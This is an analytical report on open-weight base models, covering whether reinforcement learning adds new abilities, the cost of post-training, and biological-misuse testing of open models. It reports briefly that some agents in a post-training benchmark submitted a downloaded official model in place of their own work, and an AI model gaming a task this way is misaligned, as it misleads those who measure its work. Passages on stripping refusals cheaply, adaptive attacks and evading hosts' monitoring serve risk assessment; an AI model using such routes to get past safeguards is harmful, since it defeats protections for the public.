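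| Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Karan and Du's method | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

On mathematics, just lowering the temperature, a setting anyone can change, recovered two thirds of what reinforcement learning gained, so a base model's published score depends a good deal on how the tester sampled from it. The paper's most striking figure, a lead of almost 60 points over reinforcement learning on programming, is less informative because it comes from Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. That model had already been through post-training, and reinforcement learning had lowered its programming score.

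Later work has qualified the result. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), follow-up studies found that drawing several answers and keeping the best-scoring one recovers most of the gain. Another found that sharpening can make a majority vote among answers less accurate. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) used reinforcement learning on three small instruction-tuned models, rewarding either answers the model already gave a high probability or answers that were correct. Rewarding likely answers brought limited gains, while rewarding correct ones brought larger and steadier gains. In mathematics, a model's confidence is a useful guide to whether an answer is correct, but checking the answer is more reliable.

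### The case for new ability

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities a base model lacks is ProRL, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues on unusually long training. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) summarizes ProRL as arguing that prolonged training can let a model solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. Zhang and colleagues write that the gains appeared on synthetic reasoning tasks where base models do badly.

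*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four co-authors with ProRL, found the reverse. It compared which questions models could answer before and after reinforcement learning, and found that they lost the ability to answer more questions than they gained. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two findings by proposing that early training narrows the range of questions a model can answer and prolonged training widens it again. Yue and colleagues saw no such widening by step 450 of their run, so the training would have to last longer than that.

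Totals can also hide gains and losses on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) follows individual problems through training, with 256 tries at each. Some problems that were unsolved at first were solved after training, but more went the other way, so the total fell. Part of this movement must be chance. A problem with a success rate of 0.4% goes unsolved in about a third of sets of 256 tries, and may then count as "newly solved" in the next set. But chance does not explain why the total rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks when training concentrated on problems that the model had failed eight times out of eight.

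### What the controlled studies settle

The argument is hard to settle with ordinary models because nobody outside the developer knows exactly what was in the pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in December 2025 by using small models trained on artificial arithmetic. Reinforcement learning helped those models solve harder problems only when the practice problems were slightly beyond what they could already do, but the gains could then be large. After pretraining on problems of 2 to 10 operations, practice on problems of 11 to 14 raised the share solved within 128 tries by as much as 42%, and it helped even on problems of 15 to 20. An answer counted only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

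They also varied how much of the relevant pretraining data used a particular setting, such as a school rather than a zoo in word problems. When the setting made up 0.1% of that data or less, reinforcement learning could not extend the skill to it. At 1% it could, even on the hardest problems, although the pretraining examples in that setting were all very simple. This threshold is worryingly low for anyone hoping to keep a dangerous skill out of a model by thinning out its training data.

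In July 2026, Abdulsalam and colleagues observed how a new ability forms. They invented a language in which fixed rules replace short strings of letters with a single letter, and pretrained a small model on chains of single replacements. The model then had to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to write out every step on the harder problems. The pretrained model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 tries, while the version trained by reinforcement learning could solve such problems within 16 tries.

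The trained model had learned valid shortcuts that merged several replacements into one, although the pretraining data contained no such moves. It first became better at single steps, then began to combine them, and later reused the combinations that worked. This depended on pretraining data that contained sustained runs of reductions. A model pretrained on about as many reductions, but scattered, did not get nearly as far. The result also held for Qwen3-4B, a much larger model, on simplifying logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, again within 16 tries. The starting model rarely succeeded on these problems in 1,024 tries.

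This ability may not be entirely new. The harder problems were hard only because of the length limit, and with a longer one the pretrained model might have solved some of them one step at a time. Qwen3-4B also started from a checkpoint that Abdulsalam and colleagues had already fine-tuned on single steps. Still, the pretrained model almost never produced efficient shortcuts, which are a large part of what people mean by skill.

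Both camps observed real effects, but on different tasks. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics that pretraining covers heavily, where reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable. On tasks slightly beyond what pretraining covered, reinforcement learning can teach a model procedures that the base model never shows, but only by combining skills the base model already has.

### Predicting what finishing will add

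This suggests that examining a base model could show what post-training would do for it. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, November 2026) proposes two measurements: how often the model produces a complete, correct solution over many tries, and how well it performs each component skill separately. If the model already produces some complete solutions, reinforcement learning should make them common. If it has only the component skills, the difficulty lies in combining them, and if it lacks one of those skills, someone has to teach it that skill first.

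Qu tested this on three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using two operations on five-digit strings, one that rotated the digits and one that changed the first digit. Some versions of the models could perform both operations perfectly but had never seen them combined. They solved none of 150 combined problems in 64 tries each. Reinforcement learning left two of the three models at zero, because a model that never succeeds never receives a reward. The third, Gemma-3-1B, rose to 48% on the first try. Its logs show that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once before training, so reinforcement learning had some successes to reward.

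After training on just 100 worked examples of combined problems, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6% on the first try, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 45%. With 300 examples, the figures were 75% and 99%. Qu concedes that testing component skills has not yet improved on counting complete solutions, and these are toy problems. But the Gemma result is a useful warning for anyone who tests a model before release, because a model that fails a problem 64 times in a row could still have a success rate of more than 4%, and reinforcement learning can work with much less than that. Finding no successes on a dangerous task is therefore only weak evidence of safety, while finding a few is strong evidence that someone who finishes the training could make them routine.

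Some skills seem to be missing entirely from base models. For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) pretrained 64 models of up to 8 billion parameters on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. He gave them three people's birth years, told them that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one person in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right 33% of the time. Nearly all the models scored close to that, and the best reached about 50%.

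Allen-Zhu argues that such gaps are hard to close after pretraining. In his earlier experiments, a model pretrained only on error-free mathematics did not learn to correct its own mistakes from ordinary fine-tuning. It needed about as much extra training as the pretraining itself. However, he did not test whether post-training would teach the 64 new models the birth-year task, and Trinity was trained on 17 trillion tokens, many times more than those models. The finding is better evidence about small base models than about the ones that cause most concern.

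Facts are easier to add than reasoning skills. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) had a model write 455 million tokens about how the people and ideas in 265 obscure articles and short books relate. Yang then continued the pretraining of Llama 3 8B on that text. Llama's score on questions about the originals, answered without access to them, rose from 39% to 56%. Training on the originals alone made it do worse than before.

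Someone finishing a base model can also improve it by training it on a stronger model's output. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. It solved clearly more problems than the base model at every number of tries, including the largest. What a base model can do in a thousand tries is therefore a reasonable first estimate of what reinforcement learning will make reliable, but a resourceful finisher can exceed it.

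### Picking out the right answer

Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's reasoning, not to measure its practical use. That difference is crucial for misuse. In the example above, a model that is right 2% of the time gives, on average, two or three correct answers and about 125 wrong ones in 128 tries. A programmer can run 128 programs against a test in minutes and keep the one that passes. Someone who can't tell which answers are correct and picks one at random will be right 2% of the time, the same as if they had asked once.

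Expertise helps even when it is imperfect. Suppose an expert recognizes a correct answer nine times out of ten and accepts one wrong answer in twenty. Of the 128 answers, the expert will keep about nine, of which two are probably correct. A novice who accepts half of everything will keep 64, with one or perhaps two correct. If testing each answer properly takes a week in a laboratory, the expert has two months of work and the novice has more than a year, and the novice may not be able to run the test.

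Much of the ability that researchers have found in base models can therefore be misused only where answers are easy to check. Attacks on software are the clearest example, because an attempt either works or fails and a program can detect which. Nobody can check a laboratory biology procedure by running it on a computer, and a long list of candidate answers helps a trained biologist much more than an amateur. None of these studies gave novices a biological task, so I am inferring this from results in mathematics and code, but I would be surprised if the opposite were true.

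The ways to choose an answer without a checker have limits. A majority vote works only if the correct answer is also the most common, which is unlikely for an answer that appears 2% of the time. Karan and Du's method helped on science questions, but it favours answers to which the model assigns the highest probability, and these may well be wrong where the pretraining text was thin or mistaken. A user could also ask a capable finished model to judge the answers, but someone who has such a model has less need of the base model.

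Difficulty checking answers also limits anyone who post-trains a base model. The kind of reinforcement learning that produced the large gains in mathematics requires scoring many thousands of attempts. Where attempts aren't easy to check, developers have to rely on worked examples, another model's judgement, or reasoning skills carrying over from other subjects. The results from mathematics are therefore a poor basis for predicting how much post-training would add in a laboratory science.

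### Is long agentic work latent too?

Many of the tasks that worry people most take dozens of steps, with tools and feedback along the way. Repeated attempts help much less on these tasks, because the chance of an error grows with each step. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 50-step task about 0.5% of the time, so 128 attempts give it roughly an even chance of at least one success. At 80% per step, the model can still usually do each step, but its chance of even one success in 128 attempts falls to about 0.2%.

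If the same model, which succeeds at each step 80% of the time, can check its work and try each step up to three times, it gets through a step 99.2% of the time and the whole task about 67% of the time. Much of an agent's skill is noticing that a step has failed and trying something else, and a base model has had little or no training in that.

There is still little direct evidence. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested questions that need two searches in sequence, such as the nationality of a certain film's director. With 64 tries per question and up to five rounds of searching, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 81 of 100 questions and the starting model solved 77. They conclude that training expanded what the agent could do. But the trained model solved only five questions that the starting model missed, and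 it missed one that the starting model solved. On mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, each model solved three that the other missed. The difference could easily be chance. The tasks also took only a few searches, far less than a day's work, and the starting model was already instruction-tuned.

*KARL* (2026) reports a bigger effect for a search agent built on the model GLM 4.5 Air. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the agent did better in two attempts than the starting model did in sixteen. The starting model might still have caught up with more attempts, as the base models did in mathematics. However, *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) suggests a reason to expect real gains from such training. Reinforcement learning is most likely to create abilities when combined with search, tools or new information,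 and agents have all of these.

On present evidence, a base model has less latent ability for long agentic work than for competition mathematics. It has most of the component skills, but post-training has to teach it to combine them. How much post-training is still needed will depend on the model, since developers now mid-train some base models on large collections of recorded agent work. A result from a 2025 base model may therefore be a poor guide to one released at the end of 2026.

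## What it costs to finish a base model, and who can do it

In September 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of turning its base model DeepSeek-V3 into R1, a strong reasoning model, at $294,000. R1 had alarmed investors in technology companies that January. The estimate appeared in the journal *Nature* and was the first the company had given for R1, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*.

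*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists the processor time on which the price is based. DeepSeek used 512 of Nvidia's H800 processors for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and for about 80 hours to train R1. Making the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 processor-hours.

512 × (198 + 80) + 5,000 ≈ 147,000 processor-hours

At $2 an hour, the reasoning training cost $294,000. For pretraining V3, Ettinger and colleagues quote a figure of $5.576 million, and Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates about $5.3 million from the speed of the cluster and the amount of text. The base therefore cost 18 or 19 times as much as the reasoning training, and anyone who starts from the published V3 weights skips about 95% of the computing bill.

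Both figures cover processor time for the main runs and little else. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* objects that the V3 figure omits the cost of testing new ideas, one of which took a whole team several months. It estimates that DeepSeek has spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that estimates for V3 as a whole range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million. The R1 figure also omits salaries and the trial runs on a 30-billion-parameter model that gave the company the confidence to scale up.

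These omissions don't cancel out for someone finishing a base model, because they get the benefit of V3's research free with the weights but R1's only as far as DeepSeek described it. However, more than two thirds of the $294,000 went on R1-Zero, which someone copying R1 could perhaps skip.

### Following a recipe and finding one

The data for Olmo 3 are more complete, because its developers published the processor hours for every stage. The table covers the final training runs of the 32-billion-parameter model, using figures from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026). Prices are based on $2 an hour for an H100 processor, the rate Ettinger and colleagues use.

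| Stage | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, including mid-training and longer documents | 1,103,000 | $2.2 million |
| Fine-tuning on worked reasoning, shared by both versions | 18,000 | $36,000 |
| Remaining training for the chat version | 7,000 | $14,000 |
| Remaining training for the reasoning version | 97,000 | $193,000 |

Finishing the chat version took about 2% as much computing as training the base model, and finishing the reasoning version took about 10%. Reinforcement learning accounts for nearly all of the difference. Before each round of training, the reasoning model had to generate attempts that averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The processors that updated the weights were idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for those attempts.

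But these were only the runs that the developers kept. Across both sizes of Olmo 3, fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning used about 1.8 million processor-hours, worth $3.6 million. The final runs account for $277,000 of that. The rest, about twelve times as much, went on working out the training recipe, through failed runs and comparisons of data, rewards and settings.

The Allen Institute then released the recipe, data and code. The recipe probably helps finishers more than the weights of any single model, since they can apply it to other base models. They will still have to adjust it, because Ettinger and colleagues say the theory of post-training, and of reinforcement learning in particular, is too undeveloped to predict the best settings for a given base model. The researchers therefore tried several. In the fine-tuning stage alone, they ran four candidates at once,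 each on 256 processors for 36 hours. At their hourly rate, that comes to about $74,000, twice the cost of the two runs in the table.

### A growing share of the work

In 2022 OpenAI taught GPT-3 to follow instructions using less than 2% as much compute as its pretraining took. The reasoning training for R1 cost about 5% as much as its base model, and for Olmo 3 it cost about 10% as much. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of that model's pretraining cost, and argues that open models had fallen behind closed ones partly because their developers spent too little on post-training.

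Experimental evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning's share of the training budget will keep rising. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares ways of splitting a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. More pretraining worked better when the budget was small, but the best share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget.

The trend is based on a few models, and their developers count compute differently. For instance, reinforcement learning took 8% of the compute in Olmo 3's final runs, but 17% when Morrison and colleagues also counted experiments. All of these shares are well below one third of the original training compute, the threshold at which EU guidance starts to treat whoever modifies a model as its provider.

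When post-training takes a larger share of the total computing, a base model is a less complete product, and finishing the biggest ones properly costs more. If post-training costs ten percent as much as the base model, that is about $220,000 for Olmo 3 and $10 million for a model with a $100 million pretraining run. Someone who wants to add only one skill can spend much less. Mid-training now often includes instructions and recorded agent sessions, so a base model from 2026 can be closer to a working agent than one from 2023, even if a larger share of its total computing remains to be done.

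### Skill, and knowing whether it worked

Finishing a base model takes someone who can run the training, as well as money for processors. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) says post-training "remains a highly human-intensive process". Someone has to plan each round, build suitable data, keep long jobs from crashing and test the results, often over many hours.

AI agents are beginning to do this work. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small base model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one H100, which costs about $30 at most, but no starting code or data. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve the programming ability of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Its first training job timed out after almost six hours. The agent cut the data to about a tenth and trained again, fixed an error caused by a missing file, and used the remaining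 time for a last run. The model's score rose from 0% to 37%, and the fees for using the agent were less than $5.

The best agent that March averaged 23.2% across seven tests and four base models, while the developers' own finished versions averaged 51.1%. The untouched base models averaged 7.5%, but 18.1% when the prompt included worked examples, so much of the agents' early gain may have come from getting the format right. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes an agent system that had reached 39.0% by November with the same time limit. Measured from the 18.1% that anyone could get by prompting, agents had closed 15% of the gap to the developers' versions in March and 63% in November.

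Agents do best when the target is narrow. *TrainExplorer* reports 92% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 85% for the official versions, but 11% on competition mathematics, compared with 29% for the official versions. An agent that concentrates on one test has an advantage over a developer who needs the model to be good at everything. Someone with a single harmful purpose would have the same advantage.

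These results may not carry over to large models. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters and fit on one processor, whereas a model like Trinity Large needs many processors, which creates additional engineering problems. The agents also had a ready-made scoring program for every task. Ettinger and colleagues, who had good public tests, still spent about a quarter of their fine-tuning stage on evaluation and on merging and confirming checkpoints. Someone finishing a model for dangerous laboratory work would not have such tests.

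### Who can afford what

An individual can afford to train a base model to follow basic instructions. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on 500,000 examples costs about $100, against roughly $26,000 for its pretraining. Even for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the step that taught the chat version to follow instructions took only 647 processor-hours, or $1,300. Someone with savings could afford to add strong reasoning, at least to a small model. The final runs that turned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 into a reasoning model would cost about $25,000 to repeat, if nothing went wrong.

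Pretraining is also cheap for the smallest models. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model pretrained with about $6,900 of processor time on gaming graphics cards. Withholding the weights of a model that small would therefore protect very little.

A small firm can afford to train a large model to reason well. R1 had about 660 billion parameters, and repeating its reasoning training would cost less than two experienced engineers in San Francisco earn in a year. The training can also be fairly small in scale. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) reports training a 30-billion-parameter model on 338,000 worked solutions, followed by 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Another model of the same size was trained on about 26.6 million examples, but for a much broader range of skills. Trinity Large would be cheaper to finish than its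 size suggests, because it uses only 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, although all 400 billion have to fit in memory.

The cost of training a model for long agentic tasks is harder to estimate. An agent for a single kind of task can be cheap. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter travel planner on two servers with eight processors each. To train a general agent, DeepSeek built more than 1,800 practice environments and 85,000 tasks. Arcee AI wrote in January 2026 that its competitors' reinforcement learning runs last months. A firm with Arcee's $20 million budget can also train on this scale, but a dozen people with a few hundred thousand dollars could probably train an agent for only one domain.

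A state can afford all three levels and is more likely to be short of chips and experienced staff than money. A rich state could pretrain its own base model anyway. A base release therefore makes the most difference to groups that can raise a few hundred thousand dollars but not several million. A criminal group may have that much money, but it will find it harder than a legitimate company to hire people with experience finishing base models.

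### Borrowed data and rented machines

The cheapest source of training examples is a model that someone else has already finished. Training one model on another's output, called distillation, can replace much human work. The travel planner's developers trained it on just 1,198 examples, which they got by running a much larger DeepSeek model on 5,000 cases and keeping the successful attempts. DeepSeek also uses distillation internally. It trains separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, then uses them to generate examples for training a general model. It finds that the general model is only slightly worse than the specialists.

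A company that sells access to a stronger model can limit what others distil from it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, is much worse at exploiting software flaws than its general scores would suggest. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused its developer, Moonshot AI, of distilling Anthropic's Fable. If the accusation is right, one possible explanation for the weakness is that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Moonshot could obtain few examples of that kind. These filters can't block examples generated by an open model that people run on their own machines.

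Public datasets save even more labour. The Allen Institute used about 4.9 million processor-hours on a government supercomputer to generate and filter training data for Olmo 3. These hours are not comparable with those above because the processors were of a different type. The institute has published the datasets for fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. They cover general skills, so anyone finishing a model for an unusual purpose would have to supply the specialist data.

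Hosted fine-tuning removes most of the engineering work, because the host runs the hardware. Thinking Machines, which sells a hosted fine-tuning service called Tinker, argues that the risk of such services falls between that of ordinary access and that of open weights, because customers can do more harm than by prompting alone but the host keeps some control. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument seems right for weights that exist nowhere else.

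Even a host that inspects its customers' training examples may miss a harmful purpose if each example looks innocent, and its monitoring ends if customers can download the fine-tuned model. Once a base model's weights are public, people can avoid a host's conditions by renting ordinary processors for $2.50 to $3 an hour from companies that have much less reason to look at what their customers are training. Hosted fine-tuning is therefore mostly a convenience unless the developer offers it instead of releasing the weights, in which case it is a real safeguard.

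### The cheaper route

Instead of finishing a base model, someone could take a finished open model and remove its refusals. The best published figure for the cost of doing this is second-hand. *Automated draft from LLL*, a machine-written digest, summarizes an outside safety evaluation of the open model Kimi K2.5, in which one tester removed most of the model's refusals with less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work. Afterwards the model refused 5% of harmful requests, down from 100%, and kept its core abilities.

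That is nearly 600 times cheaper than the training that produced R1. The jobs and the models differ, but the gap would still be large even if either number were substantially wrong. The tester also didn't need to plan how to teach the model to reason or use tools, because Moonshot had already done that training. Some agents in *PostTrainBench* also relied on a developer's earlier work. When told to finish a base model, they downloaded the official finished version and submitted that instead, which Rank and colleagues counted as cheating.

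A malicious person who could choose freely would therefore nearly always start from a finished model. A base model would be the better choice only if it was good enough to beat the finished models already available, and its own finished version either was not in circulation or lacked something the person wanted. Arcee AI published a chat version of Trinity Large on the same day as the two base checkpoints, so that model was not an exception. If a laboratory released only the base version of a model well ahead of other open ones, the cost of finishing it would be a real barrier until the first person to do so shared the result.

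## Tests of biological misuse ability in open models

When OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it also published a study of how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI assumed a technically skilled attacker with at least a million dollars for computing, more than three times the cost of DeepSeek's reasoning training for R1. Such an attacker could not have built the model from scratch but could train it considerably further.

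*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes two kinds of training that OpenAI's researchers gave an open-weight model. They first rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, until it refused almost none. Its score on general science questions stayed about the same. They then trained it further in biology (with a web browser) and cybersecurity, using the company's best reinforcement learning methods.

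OpenAI wanted to know whether this training would bring the model to its High risk level. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. The researchers compared the biology version with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a helpful-only version of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High.

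The table covers the four biology tests that OpenAI ran itself.

| Test | Task | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | 1 point higher | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
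| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Lower | Level with all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining failures in unpublished protocols | Set by 12 biologists with PhDs | Lower | Clearly above all three |

The released model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline. Anyone who tested only the released model would have missed this ability. But the fine-tuned version did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even though OpenAI had trained it for that skill.

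SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies risks from biotechnology, helped OpenAI run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned versions scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser and about the same as o3.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser. Taking the most common of several answers did not help. Someone who started from a base model would have no trained refusals to remove, but would first have to teach the model to use a browser.

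The cybersecurity training achieved less. OpenAI trained the model on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, but its score on harder, professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% without hints. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional challenges at least once. Many failures were in general agent skills, such as managing time and using tools, which the model's earlier training had covered extensively.

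### The decision to release gpt-oss

According to OpenAI's model card, the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either domain. The researchers thought releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities of open models but would not advance them significantly. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

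OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models without fine-tuning those models for biology, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. But it may also have underestimated gpt-oss's own abilities, because the training sets were fairly small and the tools simple. The researchers say that more pretraining on biology, including documents they had filtered out, might have raised the scores further.

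The comparison with o3 is also out of date. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that OpenAI classifies its later model GPT-5.5 as High in biology, and that Anthropic protects Claude Opus 4.8 with measures meant for models that could help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. A model that falls short of o3 is therefore well behind the best closed models of 2026. This offers some reassurance about gpt-oss, but an open model released today could be much more capable than o3 and still be behind the closed models.

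### Less demanding tests in 2026

Thinking Machines trained its helpful-only versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small just to comply with harmful requests, whereas OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss to be better at biology. The altered Inkling models gave no new help with biological or other weapons. FAR.AI, an outside research group, also looked for dangerous abilities in these areas before release, and Thinking Machines' outside testers found nothing that would meaningfully increase the risk.

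Leaving out the biology training may not have mattered much, since most of the improvement in gpt-oss came from other changes. But gpt-oss is only one model, and Thinking Machines published its conclusion without scores, so outsiders can't tell how close the models came to a worrying result.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a 32-billion-parameter programming model with three open models, including gpt-oss-120b. Meta did not fine-tune its model. On WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of potentially dangerous biological knowledge, Meta's model scored 78.1%, while the others scored between 83% and 86%. Meta concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to increase biological risks beyond those that open models already posed.

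Meta left out hostile fine-tuning because it assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is plausible for most people who might misuse a finished chatbot, but it would make no sense for a base model, because anyone who can post-train one has some of that expertise. Meta says it intends to try fine-tuning in future tests.

The most recent outside assessment covers DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek had no right to change or veto the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that the model beat human baselines on some biology tests. The model might make it easier to do certain tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses, such as working out why a laboratory experiment failed or interpreting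 DNA and protein sequences. Its dangerous abilities, including those in biology, were still below those of the best open and closed models.

Concordia AI also tested the model's safeguards with adaptive attacks, which lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. External guardrails, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, restored between 18 and 47 points, with the largest improvement in biology, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

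Concordia AI tested the model through DeepSeek's online service, so it tested the finished version. The tests show what that version can do and how easily someone can get around its refusals with prompts, but not what further training would add. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an earlier version of the model in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best models. That comparison covered five areas of general ability, but not biological misuse.

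### Few tests of base models

All of these tests started from finished or nearly finished models. OpenAI, which went furthest, began with a nearly final version of gpt-oss that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. Published biology tests of base models are rare, apart from research on filtering dangerous material out of pretraining data, which mostly uses small models. A 2024 study showed that people could get harmful text from base models without further training, but it did not show that the text would be useful in a laboratory.

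A simple test would take little work. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions, and *ICCU* (2026) notes that the knowledge they cover overlaps substantially with pretraining data. A base model should therefore be able to answer many of them when a tester puts a few worked examples in the prompt. Arcee AI already tests its base models this way on GPQA Diamond, but biology is only one of the sciences in that test.

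A low score would not prove much because, as in mathematics, a base model may be able to answer questions that it gets wrong at first. A tester should at least sample many answers to each question and count how often they are correct. On a multiple-choice test, even this would show little, because a model that picks at random will eventually choose the right option. Written answers would give better evidence, but experts would have to grade them.

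If a developer fully post-trains its own base model, a worst-case test of the resulting model gives a reasonable estimate of the biological misuse ability others could develop from the base model. Others could exceed that estimate with better methods or much more pretraining on biology. The estimate is much less reliable when the developer tests only a chat version with light post-training, such as Trinity's Preview version.

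### Beginners in a laboratory

Written tests measure what a model knows, but misusing biology also requires laboratory work. The largest trial of whether language models help beginners do such work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned each participant to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the companies' usual safety filters.

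For eight weeks, participants worked independently on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher and no instructions beyond the goal of each task. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks, which 4 of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

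The models seemed to help with some of the work. In the group that had them, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and those who succeeded finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The last four tasks were split into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.6.

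So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Before the study, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the other group would succeed. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its results are good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 but are compatible with a modest one.

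The combined estimate for the three core tasks was a 1.32-fold increase in success, which would still be small in absolute terms. If 6.6% of beginners succeed with the internet alone, an increase of that size would raise the number of successes per hundred beginners from about seven to about nine.

One of the models available in the trial was o3, so the trial gives a rough idea of how much a model with high scores on written tests helped beginners. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on the tests that SecureBio helped run, so there is no obvious reason to expect that it would have helped beginners in the same laboratory much more than the trial's models did.

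### What written tests miss

Experts usually write the questions in biology tests, using precise technical terms and including the information a model needs. The beginners in the trial often did not know what to ask or whether an answer was wrong. In a task that involved assembling DNA, the models frequently suggested incorrect sequences and materials. People with models placed their first orders for materials sooner, but were about as likely as the internet group to order the correct ones.

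Some laboratory skills are also hard to describe in words, such as keeping cells free of contamination or judging by eye whether they are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Two fifths of the people with models never uploaded a picture to one. Those who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

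Trials done entirely on a computer can't detect these problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for instance, ten people without a scientific background worked on written questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did longer computer tasks. Such trials are useful for studying planning and data analysis, but participants don't have to keep anything alive. Hong and colleagues describe earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work as rare, and either short or very small (ten participants or fewer).

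A few researchers think that evaluators overrate practical know-how as a barrier. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. They argue that safety assessments that rely on this barrier may create a false sense of security. One attacker's success is weak evidence about how many others would fail, and making explosives is different from growing a virus. Still, five people in the trial completed the core tasks with only the internet. This is some evidence against the assumption that beginners can't learn these skills alone, although the trial spared them the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

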